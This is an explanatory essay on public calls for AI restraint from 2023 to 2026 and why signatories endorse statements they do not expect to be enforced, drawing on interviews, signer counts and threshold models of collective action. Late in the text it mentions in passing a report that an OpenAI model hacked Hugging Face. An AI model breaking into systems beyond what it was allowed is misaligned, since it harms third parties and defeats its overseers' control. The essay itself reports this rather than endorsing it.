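# Why people sign calls for AI restraint they do not expect to be enforced, and whether such statements change behaviour

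## The public statements and what they asked for

Since March 2023, AI researchers, company employees and chief executives have published a series of calls for restraint, which are public requests to pause, slow or limit the development of advanced AI. Some are addressed to every AI laboratory, others to the US government or the speaker's own company. Hardly any included a way to enforce the request, and some of the people behind them never expected anyone to comply.

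Elon Musk is the best-known case of someone signing a call for AI restraint without expecting others to heed it. On 29 March 2023 Fortune (2023) named him among more than 1,100 people who had signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on the most advanced AI systems. Three months later Musk said he had not thought anyone would agree to it. He may have signed anyway to be on record or, less generously, to get competitors to stop while he caught up. Weighing such explanations requires knowing what the letter asked for, whom it addressed, and what would have happened to a laboratory that ignored it.

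A *frontier company* trains the most capable AI models of its time; in 2026 that means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of rivals. A *pause* stops a defined activity for a period, usually the training of models above a certain level. *Pacing* is looser, because work continues but a company or government deliberately limits how fast AI capabilities advance. *Enforcement* is any arrangement that both detects and penalizes breaches of a rule. Without penalties, inspectors can only report a breach, and even a heavy fine is no use against a training run that nobody outside the company can see.

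### The two statements of 2023

Musk signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check. The letter also asked policymakers for other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

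The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than it is known for. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, which the institute published on 31 March 2023, explained that the proposal concerned the few developers able to train something bigger than GPT-4. It would not halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The letter had not defined "more powerful", and the institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. It conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, and hoped the companies would use the time to coordinate. It also guessed that the companies would like a pause themselves and that competition was holding them back. Their own employees wrote something similar three years later.

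The letter used the word "verifiable" but gave no method for detecting breaches. The consequences of a breach depended entirely on governments, which had made no commitments.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign, and the institute acknowledged that not all of them agreed with all of it. Signers were therefore endorsing someone else's wording, and the text may not match their precise views.

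Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, according to Fortune. The PDF edition lists Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, first among the prominent signatories. Fortune reported 1,100 signatories, and two days later the institute claimed more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors. By 3 August 2026 its counter stood at 31,810. The earliest lists deserve some suspicion, because the text leaked onto social media before its release and people maliciously added names that did not belong. The institute said it had since tightened its checks and that the names at the top were genuine.

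The second statement of 2023, published in May by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, was a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed, as did his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later described it as an open letter "acknowledging AI extinction risks", which is about right. The statement has no addressee or deadline and specifies no action, so there is nothing to enforce. This probably helps to explain who signed, since the head of a frontier company could sign it and continue a training run without contradicting it.

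### From a prohibition to a request for tools

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for much more than the six-month pause the institute called for in 2023. (The institute's own index of open letters dates the statement 22 September, a month before the public launch.) The signatories call for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until somebody shows that there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in", whereas the 2023 pause could have expired on its own. The statement does not specify who would measure the consensus or the buy-in.

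The text also names no addressee. Only states can prohibit things, so it can fairly be read as a request to governments that leaves lawmakers to work out the enforcement. The organisers' stated aim, which was more modest than a ban, was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. A statement with that aim can succeed even if no government acts on it.

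Its supporters were an unusual mixture. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide. At the launch, Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* put the number of public figures at more than 800. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, introducing the letter, gave a total of over 50,000 signatories. Later counts disagree. The statement's own site showed 71,390 on 26 July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's index of letters showed 134,015 on 3 August. The two counters probably include different things, or one was out of date, since it is hard to believe that more than 60,000 people signed in the eight days between. Anyone quoting a figure should therefore give the counter and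 the date.

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI developers released the next statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They note that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development once it is automated.

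The thousand or so AI workers asked for a way to slow AI development and left open when, or whether, anyone should use it, though people often summarise their statement as a call for a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote that the signatories were not asking anyone to pause or slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the same and found the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her that the many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted to have the option, with a third party to back it up when the time came.

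Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* do want a slowdown and said so in comments published on the same page. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, was more restrained. He signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and he added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the US government. The statement carried 76 personal comments, about one for every fifteen signatures, which is too few and too self-selected a group to show what the other signers wanted.

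The statement had 1,134 signers on the day of release and 1,171 in a copy of the site from 29 July; Nolan reported more than 1,200 by that afternoon. The signers' seniority is more striking than their number. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The text contains no enforcement, which is to be expected, since its only request is that somebody build the means of enforcement.

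### The chief executives' proposals

Six weeks later, on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* as its sole author, with a frontier company behind him. He went beyond asking for tools: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take adequate time to make each system safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought the 2023 idea of a pause "made little sense back then" because people could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available at the time.

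Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic promised to take one on its own, by admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access close to an employee's. The other two steps need the cooperation of rival companies and then of foreign governments. The evaluators would handle the detection half of enforcement. For the other half, Amodei looked mainly to the law, but *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him also urging companies to set voluntary standards together in the meantime, since legislation is slow.

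Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed and said his company would take in evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the call. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Three and a half years after the pause letter, Musk was again backing a call for restraint while doubting its central request.

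On 30 November Amodei published a sequel addressed mostly to legislators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a law on frontier AI:

- risk assessments that companies must carry out
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance
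- pacing of the frontier as a whole

He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the essay, he also announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) highlighted two of them, a delay to the training of its next model and an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on improving later models.

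Part 2 is the most useful of these texts on enforcement. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both positions but doubted that the rules would be effective. He could not see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. Amodei objects to pausing partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. Mowshowitz noted that this is a reason only against a one-sided pause, and he wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. The question is reasonable, because only someone who thinks a pause is infeasible, but not bad, is asking for less than he would like.

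Within hours, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It sets out two principles for shared industry standards. There should be limits, adjustable over time, on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed capability threshold. The company added that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and said every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

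InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments might play. Breaches could also be hard to detect. The company wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text, and it has begun publishing its own scores. But the scores come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders cannot check, and Pachocki has conceded that they are hard to compare between laboratories. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

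### Four kinds of statement

Speakers can do four different things in these texts: assert that a risk exists, ask governments to act, promise to hold back only if named others do the same, or announce what they will do whatever anyone else does. Most of the texts mix these, but critics tend to ask the same question of all of them, whether the speakers meant it.

| Statement | Claim of risk | Request to governments | Conditional pledge | Own action |
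|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes | As a fallback; the main request is to laboratories | No | No |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | No addressee | No | No |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes | Yes, by implication | No | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amodei's two essays, September and November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly: limits for companies to agree together | Yes |
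| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Yes | Left open | Partly: standards for all laboratories | Yes |

A claim of risk is insincere if the speaker does not believe it. The speaker's job is weak evidence either way, since a person can think a technology is dangerous and still build it, perhaps hoping to build it better than another company would.

When a statement asks governments for a rule, the relevant question is whether the speaker wants that rule. A chief executive can consistently ask for a limit on the speed of AI development while continuing at his old pace, but he contradicts himself if he lobbies against the limit in private. Expecting the request to fail does not show that he doesn't want it, because people often ask for things they do not expect to get. The same reasoning applies to the professors who signed the pause letter, since its main request was to laboratories and they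 had no giant training runs to halt. A signer's own conduct matters more if he had an AI company, because he could have done some of what he was asking.

Conditional pledges are the rarest kind in the table. Amodei and OpenAI both describe limits that rivals would accept together, but they present these as something for the industry to work out, and neither makes an offer with named partners and a date. A speaker can't break a conditional pledge until the others have met its condition, so a cynic who is confident they never will can make one with little risk.

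Announcements about one's own actions are the easiest to test. For example, one can check whether the evaluators have their desks and their access. Promises such as Anthropic's to stop if it came to think safe AI impossible, or OpenAI's never to build superintelligence that escapes human control, are exceptions. They are harder to test because the company that made the promise also decides when it applies.

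Musk's 2023 signature counts as a request. His later remark shows that he did not expect the laboratories to agree, but not whether he wanted them to.

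## What signatories say about their own reasons

At a technology conference in France on 16 June 2023, Musk admitted that he had had low hopes for the pause letter, but gave a reason for signing it: "for the record I just want to say, 'I think we should pause.'" Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, reported that he also repeated his call for strong regulation and said that AI would most likely turn out well. He may have wanted his warning on record in case things go badly, but the remark fits about as well with wanting to profit from a pause by his rivals, a motive he would be unlikely to admit on stage.

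Most of the other early signers had less at stake than Musk. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of them why they had signed.

### The MIT study

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest in writing. Almost all the conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May 2023, about a month after the letter came out. The study was a paper for a course on applied data science and was not peer-reviewed. Struckman and Kupiec call the sample "exceptionally small" and the sampling bias "unabashed".

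Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who runs a British research firm, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Some respondents also disagreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory admitted to not having read all of it.

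Despite the letter's warnings of catastrophe, relatively few of its signers saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. MIT News, citing a report in Wired, singled this out as the study's surprising finding. Far more signers worried about jobs, misinformation, and the power of a few large companies.

Benjamin Rosman, a professor of computer science in South Africa, explained how people could sign a text they disliked. Nobody agrees with everything in such a document, he said, so "you weigh it up", and on average the sentiment matched what he believed.

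Struckman and Kupiec found that all the respondents wanted AI development to slow down, and identified three audiences they hoped to reach. Rosman argued that engineers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with advanced AI there may be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". A person can believe this without thinking that six months is the right length for a pause or expecting any company to observe it.

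The letter's first audience was the developers. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, said that it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Managers might need that cover because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and they could cite a letter from a thousand experts to justify the loss. Reiner thought the companies had slowed a little, though he conceded that nobody could know. Perilli thought this was naive. He did not believe that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans in all areas, would let a group of researchers get in the way.

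Other signers wanted to influence regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. Many wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who researches how models behave in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks "even if the moratorium failed". Baeza-Yates also wanted this attention. He disliked both the letter's request and its reasoning, but he could see that the famous names at the top would give it some public impact.

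These reasons largely explain why someone would sign a request that he expects companies to refuse. A signer who wants a minister or a newspaper reader to take notice can succeed even if every laboratory carries on training. Of the three audiences, only the developers had to change their behaviour for the signature to work. Even then, cover is useful to a cautious manager whose company never formally pauses.

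The answers also show that a signature reveals little about policy views, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause. James Koppel, a software researcher, and Perilli signed the same call for a pause. Koppel thinks it unsafe to build anything more powerful than GPT-4, and would give up powerful AI over even a 1% chance that it eradicates humankind. Perilli does not want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing", and would settle for regulators who can inspect its data and training methods.

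### An organiser and two professors

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the campaign for the letter as president of the Future of Life Institute, explained his reasons six months later. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of being branded "Luddite scaremongers" if they said so. His key goal was "to make people feel safe having the conversation" about whether to slow down. He had never expected an immediate pause, and he considered the Senate hearings and the newly confident politicians an overwhelming success.

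The aim Tegmark described is more specific than attracting public attention. He was talking about people who were already worried but kept quiet, and for them the useful part of the letter was the list of signatories. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said something similar about his organisation's extinction statement. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reports that he called it a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said it was a misconception that only a handful of people in the field had such fears.

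Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Sweden, had been talking about the risks of AI for more than a decade when he signed the pause letter. In AIM's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, he said that the signatories had "put the safety issue and the risk issue on the public agenda". He thought the six months were neither realistic nor sufficient, and served "for concreteness, to get the discussion going". That seems a sensible reason for a campaigner to name a figure, since newspapers can report a demand for six months more easily than general unease. But Häggström was speaking for all the signatories, most of whom had no part in choosing the six months.

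He also told his interviewer that the letter was a success because they were having that conversation. By that standard it could hardly have failed, since even an interview about whether it had failed would count as success.

Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, gave AIM a different reason. He signed because large technology companies alone were governing an increasingly powerful technology, and he wanted democratic control of it. His stated complaint had little to do with speed. If an elected government had chosen to let AI development continue at full pace, that would have largely resolved his complaint but would not have addressed Rosman's.

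### Refusing one letter and signing the next

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, refused to sign the pause letter but signed the extinction statement about two months later. The excerpts of his explanation now circulating online come from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (Penguin Press, March 2026). Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for the book, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow.

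Hassabis read the pause letter as a literal proposal and asked how it would work. He questioned who would have stopped apart from the signatories, and who would have monitored a pause that had to cover the whole world, including China. He also thought that a pause could make things worse. If everyone stopped training for ten years while the makers of chips and data centres carried on, he argued, a gifted teenager in a garage might end up with a computer as powerful as one of today's data centres, and "random actors" would have replaced the handful of companies that now know each other.

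Hassabis hesitated over the extinction statement too, and would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He told Mallaby that he signed because he wanted people with standing in the field to contradict the claim that AI carried no risk. He was thinking of Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, who had been telling people there was little to worry about. Anyone told that LeCun saw no need for a debate could now reply that Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Amodei saw one. Hassabis believed that a conversation with governments and the public required such a reply.

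Vardi and Hassabis both had little faith in the pause letter, but only Vardi signed it. He disagreed with almost every line, but was glad to add his name to what he saw as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Hassabis refused because he thought signing a proposal meant supporting it. Whether someone signs a call for restraint he expects to fail therefore depends a lot on what he thinks a signature means, and probably also on the consequences he would face. Reporters would have asked Hassabis, as head of Google DeepMind, whether he had stopped training, but Vardi would not have faced that question.

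### The employees of July 2026

The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had less to explain, because many of them thought that what they were asking for was possible. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer, gave "I agree with the statement" as his only reason for signing in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), a blog post he wrote two days after the release. He was answering critics who suspected the signers of hyping their products or seeking regulatory capture, in which firms shape regulation to serve their own interests. He believed that everyone he knew among the signers was sincere. He suspected that the critics were partly afraid, since it would be disturbing if people really thought things were this serious, and he replied, "Well, we do and it is disturbing."

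O'Callahan's word is some evidence about his friends, whom he knows and most of the critics do not. It is much weaker evidence about the chief executives and company strategists who signed the same list. His guess about the critics' fear is also a claim about hidden motives, the kind of argument he was objecting to.

Many of the other comments are about the value of having the option to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, collected several in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not know "whether or when" anyone would need to slow AI down, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that a change of pace would be hard to coordinate and would need preparation. Some comments are more personal. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who has spent three years evaluating what AI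 models can do, wrote under *Pacing the Frontier* that the recent pace had still shocked him. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

Views still vary widely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping and promised followers to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever". The statement asks only for tools, which leaves room for both views. This is much more comfortable for signers than in 2023, when someone like Vardi had to sign a demand he thought mistaken, but it also means that a signature commits them to less.

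### How far to trust these accounts

Everyone quoted above on why they signed the pause letter was speaking after it had begun to fail. By late April 2023 the laboratories had shown no sign of pausing, and by September the six months were over. Someone who had sincerely hoped for a pause in March had a motive to remember a more modest aim by the summer, because it is more comfortable to say they wanted a debate than to admit they were wrong about what OpenAI would do. The headlines and hearings that followed the letter could also have led signatories to remember these as their original aim.

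Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said in March 2023 that the people behind the letter had probably "intended it" as "a conversation starter", so the signers did not have to invent this reading later. Pichai ran one of the companies that they wanted to pause, however, and it suited him not to take the demand literally. The Future of Life Institute treated the pause as a real demand in both the letter and its FAQ. This is in tension with Tegmark's later account but does not contradict it, because a campaigner who publicly called his own demand hopeless would defeat it.

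Signatories' statements that they expected little are the most believable part of their accounts. Many well-informed people objected that a pause would not work. Hinton, for instance, told NPR that if the research did not happen in America, it would happen in China. A researcher who signed in the first weeks would have had to be unusually optimistic to think the companies would agree. Signatories' specific motives are harder to check, because a signature looks the same whether the signer wanted to alert regulators or to be listed alongside people they respected.

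Of the 143 people Struckman and Kupiec wrote to, 106 did not reply. Even if all 37 who did had given up on a pause before they signed, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 26%, if the other 106 had all been hopeful, to 100%, if none had. The true share is probably far above 26%, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply. That assumption is risky because people who answer a student's email about their motives are likely to be those who are happy to discuss them. A founder who signed to slow down a competitor, for example, would be unlikely to reply.

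Struckman and Kupiec let every interviewee read and approve the passages about them. This guards against misquotation, but it also lets people improve how they come across. The person who admitted to not having read the whole letter was anonymous, which may not be a coincidence.

Signatories wrote the July 2026 comments at or around the release, before anyone could know what the statement would achieve, so the comments avoid the problem of hindsight. But they are also advocacy. The organisers published them beside the statement to persuade readers, and an employee writing under his own name, where his employer and the public can read it, will choose his best reason. A week earlier, news had also broken that an OpenAI model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That shock may have led some people to sign who would not have signed in June, even if they gave a general principle as their reason.

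A person can have several motives for one signature. Alessandro Saffiotti, a Swedish computer scientist, told the MIT students that he wanted to raise awareness among both the public and politicians, which puts him under two of their headings. Suppose a professor wants AI to slow down, wants to be listed with the other signatories, and has had a personal email from someone he admires. If any two of these would have been enough, no single one was decisive, and the one he names to an interviewer may be the one he finds easiest to say. The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers in the weeks before publication. The invitation was very likely part of the reason many of them signed, but being asked is not among the four reasons in the study.

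### What a better study would look like

Researchers can also study who signed a letter, which does not depend on signatories being honest about their motives. Mathematicians did this after a dispute over diversity statements in academic hiring produced three rival open letters. *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity* (2019) used crowdsourcing to infer the signatories' sex, ethnicity and career position. It found that women and members of underrepresented groups were relatively more common among signatories of the letter that stressed diversity and social justice. White men in secure posts at research universities made up a strong majority of those who signed the letter calling for open debate.

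Comparing the letters' signatories can mislead, however. *Data Analysis of the Responses to Professor Abigail Thompson's Statement* (2020) notes that the letters reached different people. The first was posted on a public blog and shared hundreds of times on social media. The organisers of the letter against diversity statements sent it through selected email chains, mostly to tenured professors, because they feared that signing could damage a younger colleague's career. So the many tenured names under it partly reflect who received it and who could sign with less risk to their career.

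The same caution applies to the July 2026 signatures. Andrew Trask counted the signers from each company on the evening of the release and divided each count by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reprinted the figures.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

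Anthropic employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google employees. They may be more worried about AI, but signing was also safer for them because their chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the statement. The statement may also have reached more of them. Mowshowitz thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people, which would distort the comparison further. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know who was invited, and compare signers with colleagues of the same rank and in the same kind of job who declined.

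Interviews would still be necessary, and they should be anonymous. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such interviews are feasible inside the industry. It reports interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025, with participants who included current and former research scientists at frontier companies. The interviewers promised anonymity and asked how companies and others should respond if AI began to automate AI research. This was not a study of signatories, but it took place almost a year before *Pacing the Frontier*, and interviews should come before the letter, as these did. A researcher who records people's views first can later check, with their permission, which of them signed, and the reasons they gave cannot be a response to how the letter turned out.

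Struckman and Kupiec sensibly had people rate separately, from one to five, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen. But they also charted the two sets of answers separately, so the charts don't show how many people wanted a pause they did not expect, giving a high answer to the first question and a low answer to the second. A person who gave two low answers signed for some other reason. It would also help to ask whether people would have signed if their names had stayed secret, because a signer who only wanted to register a view might say yes, while one who wanted to influence others would have little reason to sign.

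A survey can estimate how many signatories had a motive they would not like to admit, without asking anyone to admit it. The researcher gives half the signatories a list of four harmless reasons for signing and asks how many apply, so nobody has to say which ones. The other half get the same list with a fifth reason added, such as "it helps my employer". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, then about 30% of the second group counted the extra reason. The method needs a large sample. If individual answers typically vary by about one reason around the average, a survey of all 1,171 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 29 July would estimate the share to within about 11 percentage points either way. With 37 respondents, the margin would be more than 60 points, too wide to be useful.

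The most informative people to interview might be those who signed one statement and refused another. Like Hassabis, Altman and Amodei stayed off the pause letter in 2023 but signed the extinction statement about two months later. Their jobs had not changed and their views on AI risk probably had not changed much, so they probably chose differently because of the texts themselves or what they stood to lose by signing each one.

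## How a joint letter turns private worry into common knowledge

AI company employees appealed to the US government in *Pacing the Frontier*, but their colleagues and rivals could also read the letter and learn something about one another that they might not have found out in conversation. These other readers weaken the objection in Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* that appealing to the current government "seems like a gesture they must know is futile".

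Suppose an engineer thinks AI development is moving too fast. She says nothing at work because she believes few colleagues agree, and being seen as an alarmist could keep her from being promoted. Many of them have the same worry and keep quiet for the same reason, so their silence reinforces the belief that few people agree. Then a letter with a thousand signatures comes out. She learns that the worry is common and that her colleagues now know this too, so she can raise the subject at the next meeting without first checking privately who agrees.

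The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing a preference other than one's real one because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that it can hide widespread discontent even from the people who share it. An engineer worried about AI does this mildly if she keeps quiet, and fully if she tells her manager how excited she is about the next model.

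People who learn that others share their worry may still not act on it. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that people need common knowledge when each will act only if others do, and that public ceremonies help create it because everyone present can see everyone else watching.

A small example in the style of Chwe's work on collective action shows the difference. Four researchers are each willing to speak up if at least three of the four do. They sit around a square table, and each confides in her two neighbours but not in the person opposite. Each therefore knows of three willing people, including herself, which is enough. But Anna cannot be sure that her neighbour Beth will speak up. Beth's other neighbour is Carla, who sits opposite Anna, so Anna does not know whether Carla is willing. If Carla is not, Beth knows of only two willing people and will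 stay quiet. Anna therefore stays quiet, and the other three do the same for the same reason. If all four names were posted on a noticeboard, they could all speak up, even though each would learn of only one more willing person.

### Why ten worried people can produce one speaker

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled people deciding one after another. He gave each person a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model covers any yes-or-no choice whose drawbacks or benefits depend on how many others make it. Strikes are the closest of his examples to an employees' letter. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, since they have more to lose by being among the first to strike.

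Suppose ten employees each have a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak up before they will, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks unprompted. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, only the first person speaks, because nobody is willing to go second. The other nine stay silent, including eight who spoke in the first case and whose thresholds haven't changed.

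Granovetter wrote the rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. Here r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, meaning that the people who have joined are exactly those willing to join at that level. In numbers of people, the two groups of ten look like this:

| Speakers so far | People willing, original group | People willing, changed group |
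|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

The groups differ only when one person has spoken, which is where the changed group stops. If a second person spoke, others would follow until ten had spoken.

An organiser can get the group past the gap by collecting the names privately and releasing them all at once. Everyone on the list then sees nine other names, which is enough even for the person with threshold 9, and nobody has had to go second in public. Ten speakers is as stable an outcome for this group as one speaker, but the group would never reach it if people acted one at a time.

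This moves the difficulty earlier, because the person with threshold 9 has to believe when she signs that nine others will sign too. The organiser can help by promising to publish only if enough people sign. Otherwise, she has to trust the organiser's guess about how many will.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a group less sensitive to small changes in its membership. In the changed group of ten, one person speaking on impulse would be enough to restart the process. Some people in real offices are impulsive, so the model without randomness probably overstates how often one missing person stalls the process.

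Still, Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and his results support this. He also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people join. Just above that figure, nearly everyone joins, although the average threshold is the same.

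It also matters who the others are. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, so he stays out. If he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and each friend counts double for him, he perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. But friends who stay out also count double. When friendships were added to simulations of the crowd with evenly spread thresholds, the most common result fell from 100 rioters to one. A letter that lists names and employers can similarly encourage a reader to sign or deter her, because she will look for people on her own team and may find none.

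### How the July 2026 letter gathered its names

Employees circulated *Pacing the Frontier* inside their companies before its release. Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question*, relaying a Bloomberg story, said it was circulating at OpenAI and Anthropic and had reached Google DeepMind, but that it was unclear how many people would sign. Early signers therefore took some risk without knowing how many others would join them. The public list had 1,134 names on the first day. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later put the total at more than 1,290, so about seven in eight of them were on the list by the end of the first day.

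An earlier staff letter grew mostly in public. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported an early count of just over 200 signers, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put it at nearly a thousand. So a letter can also succeed by growing in public, if enough people are willing to sign early. The larger first-day list in July doesn't prove that collecting signatures privately works better, because the shock of the Hugging Face hack may have lowered everybody's threshold for signing.

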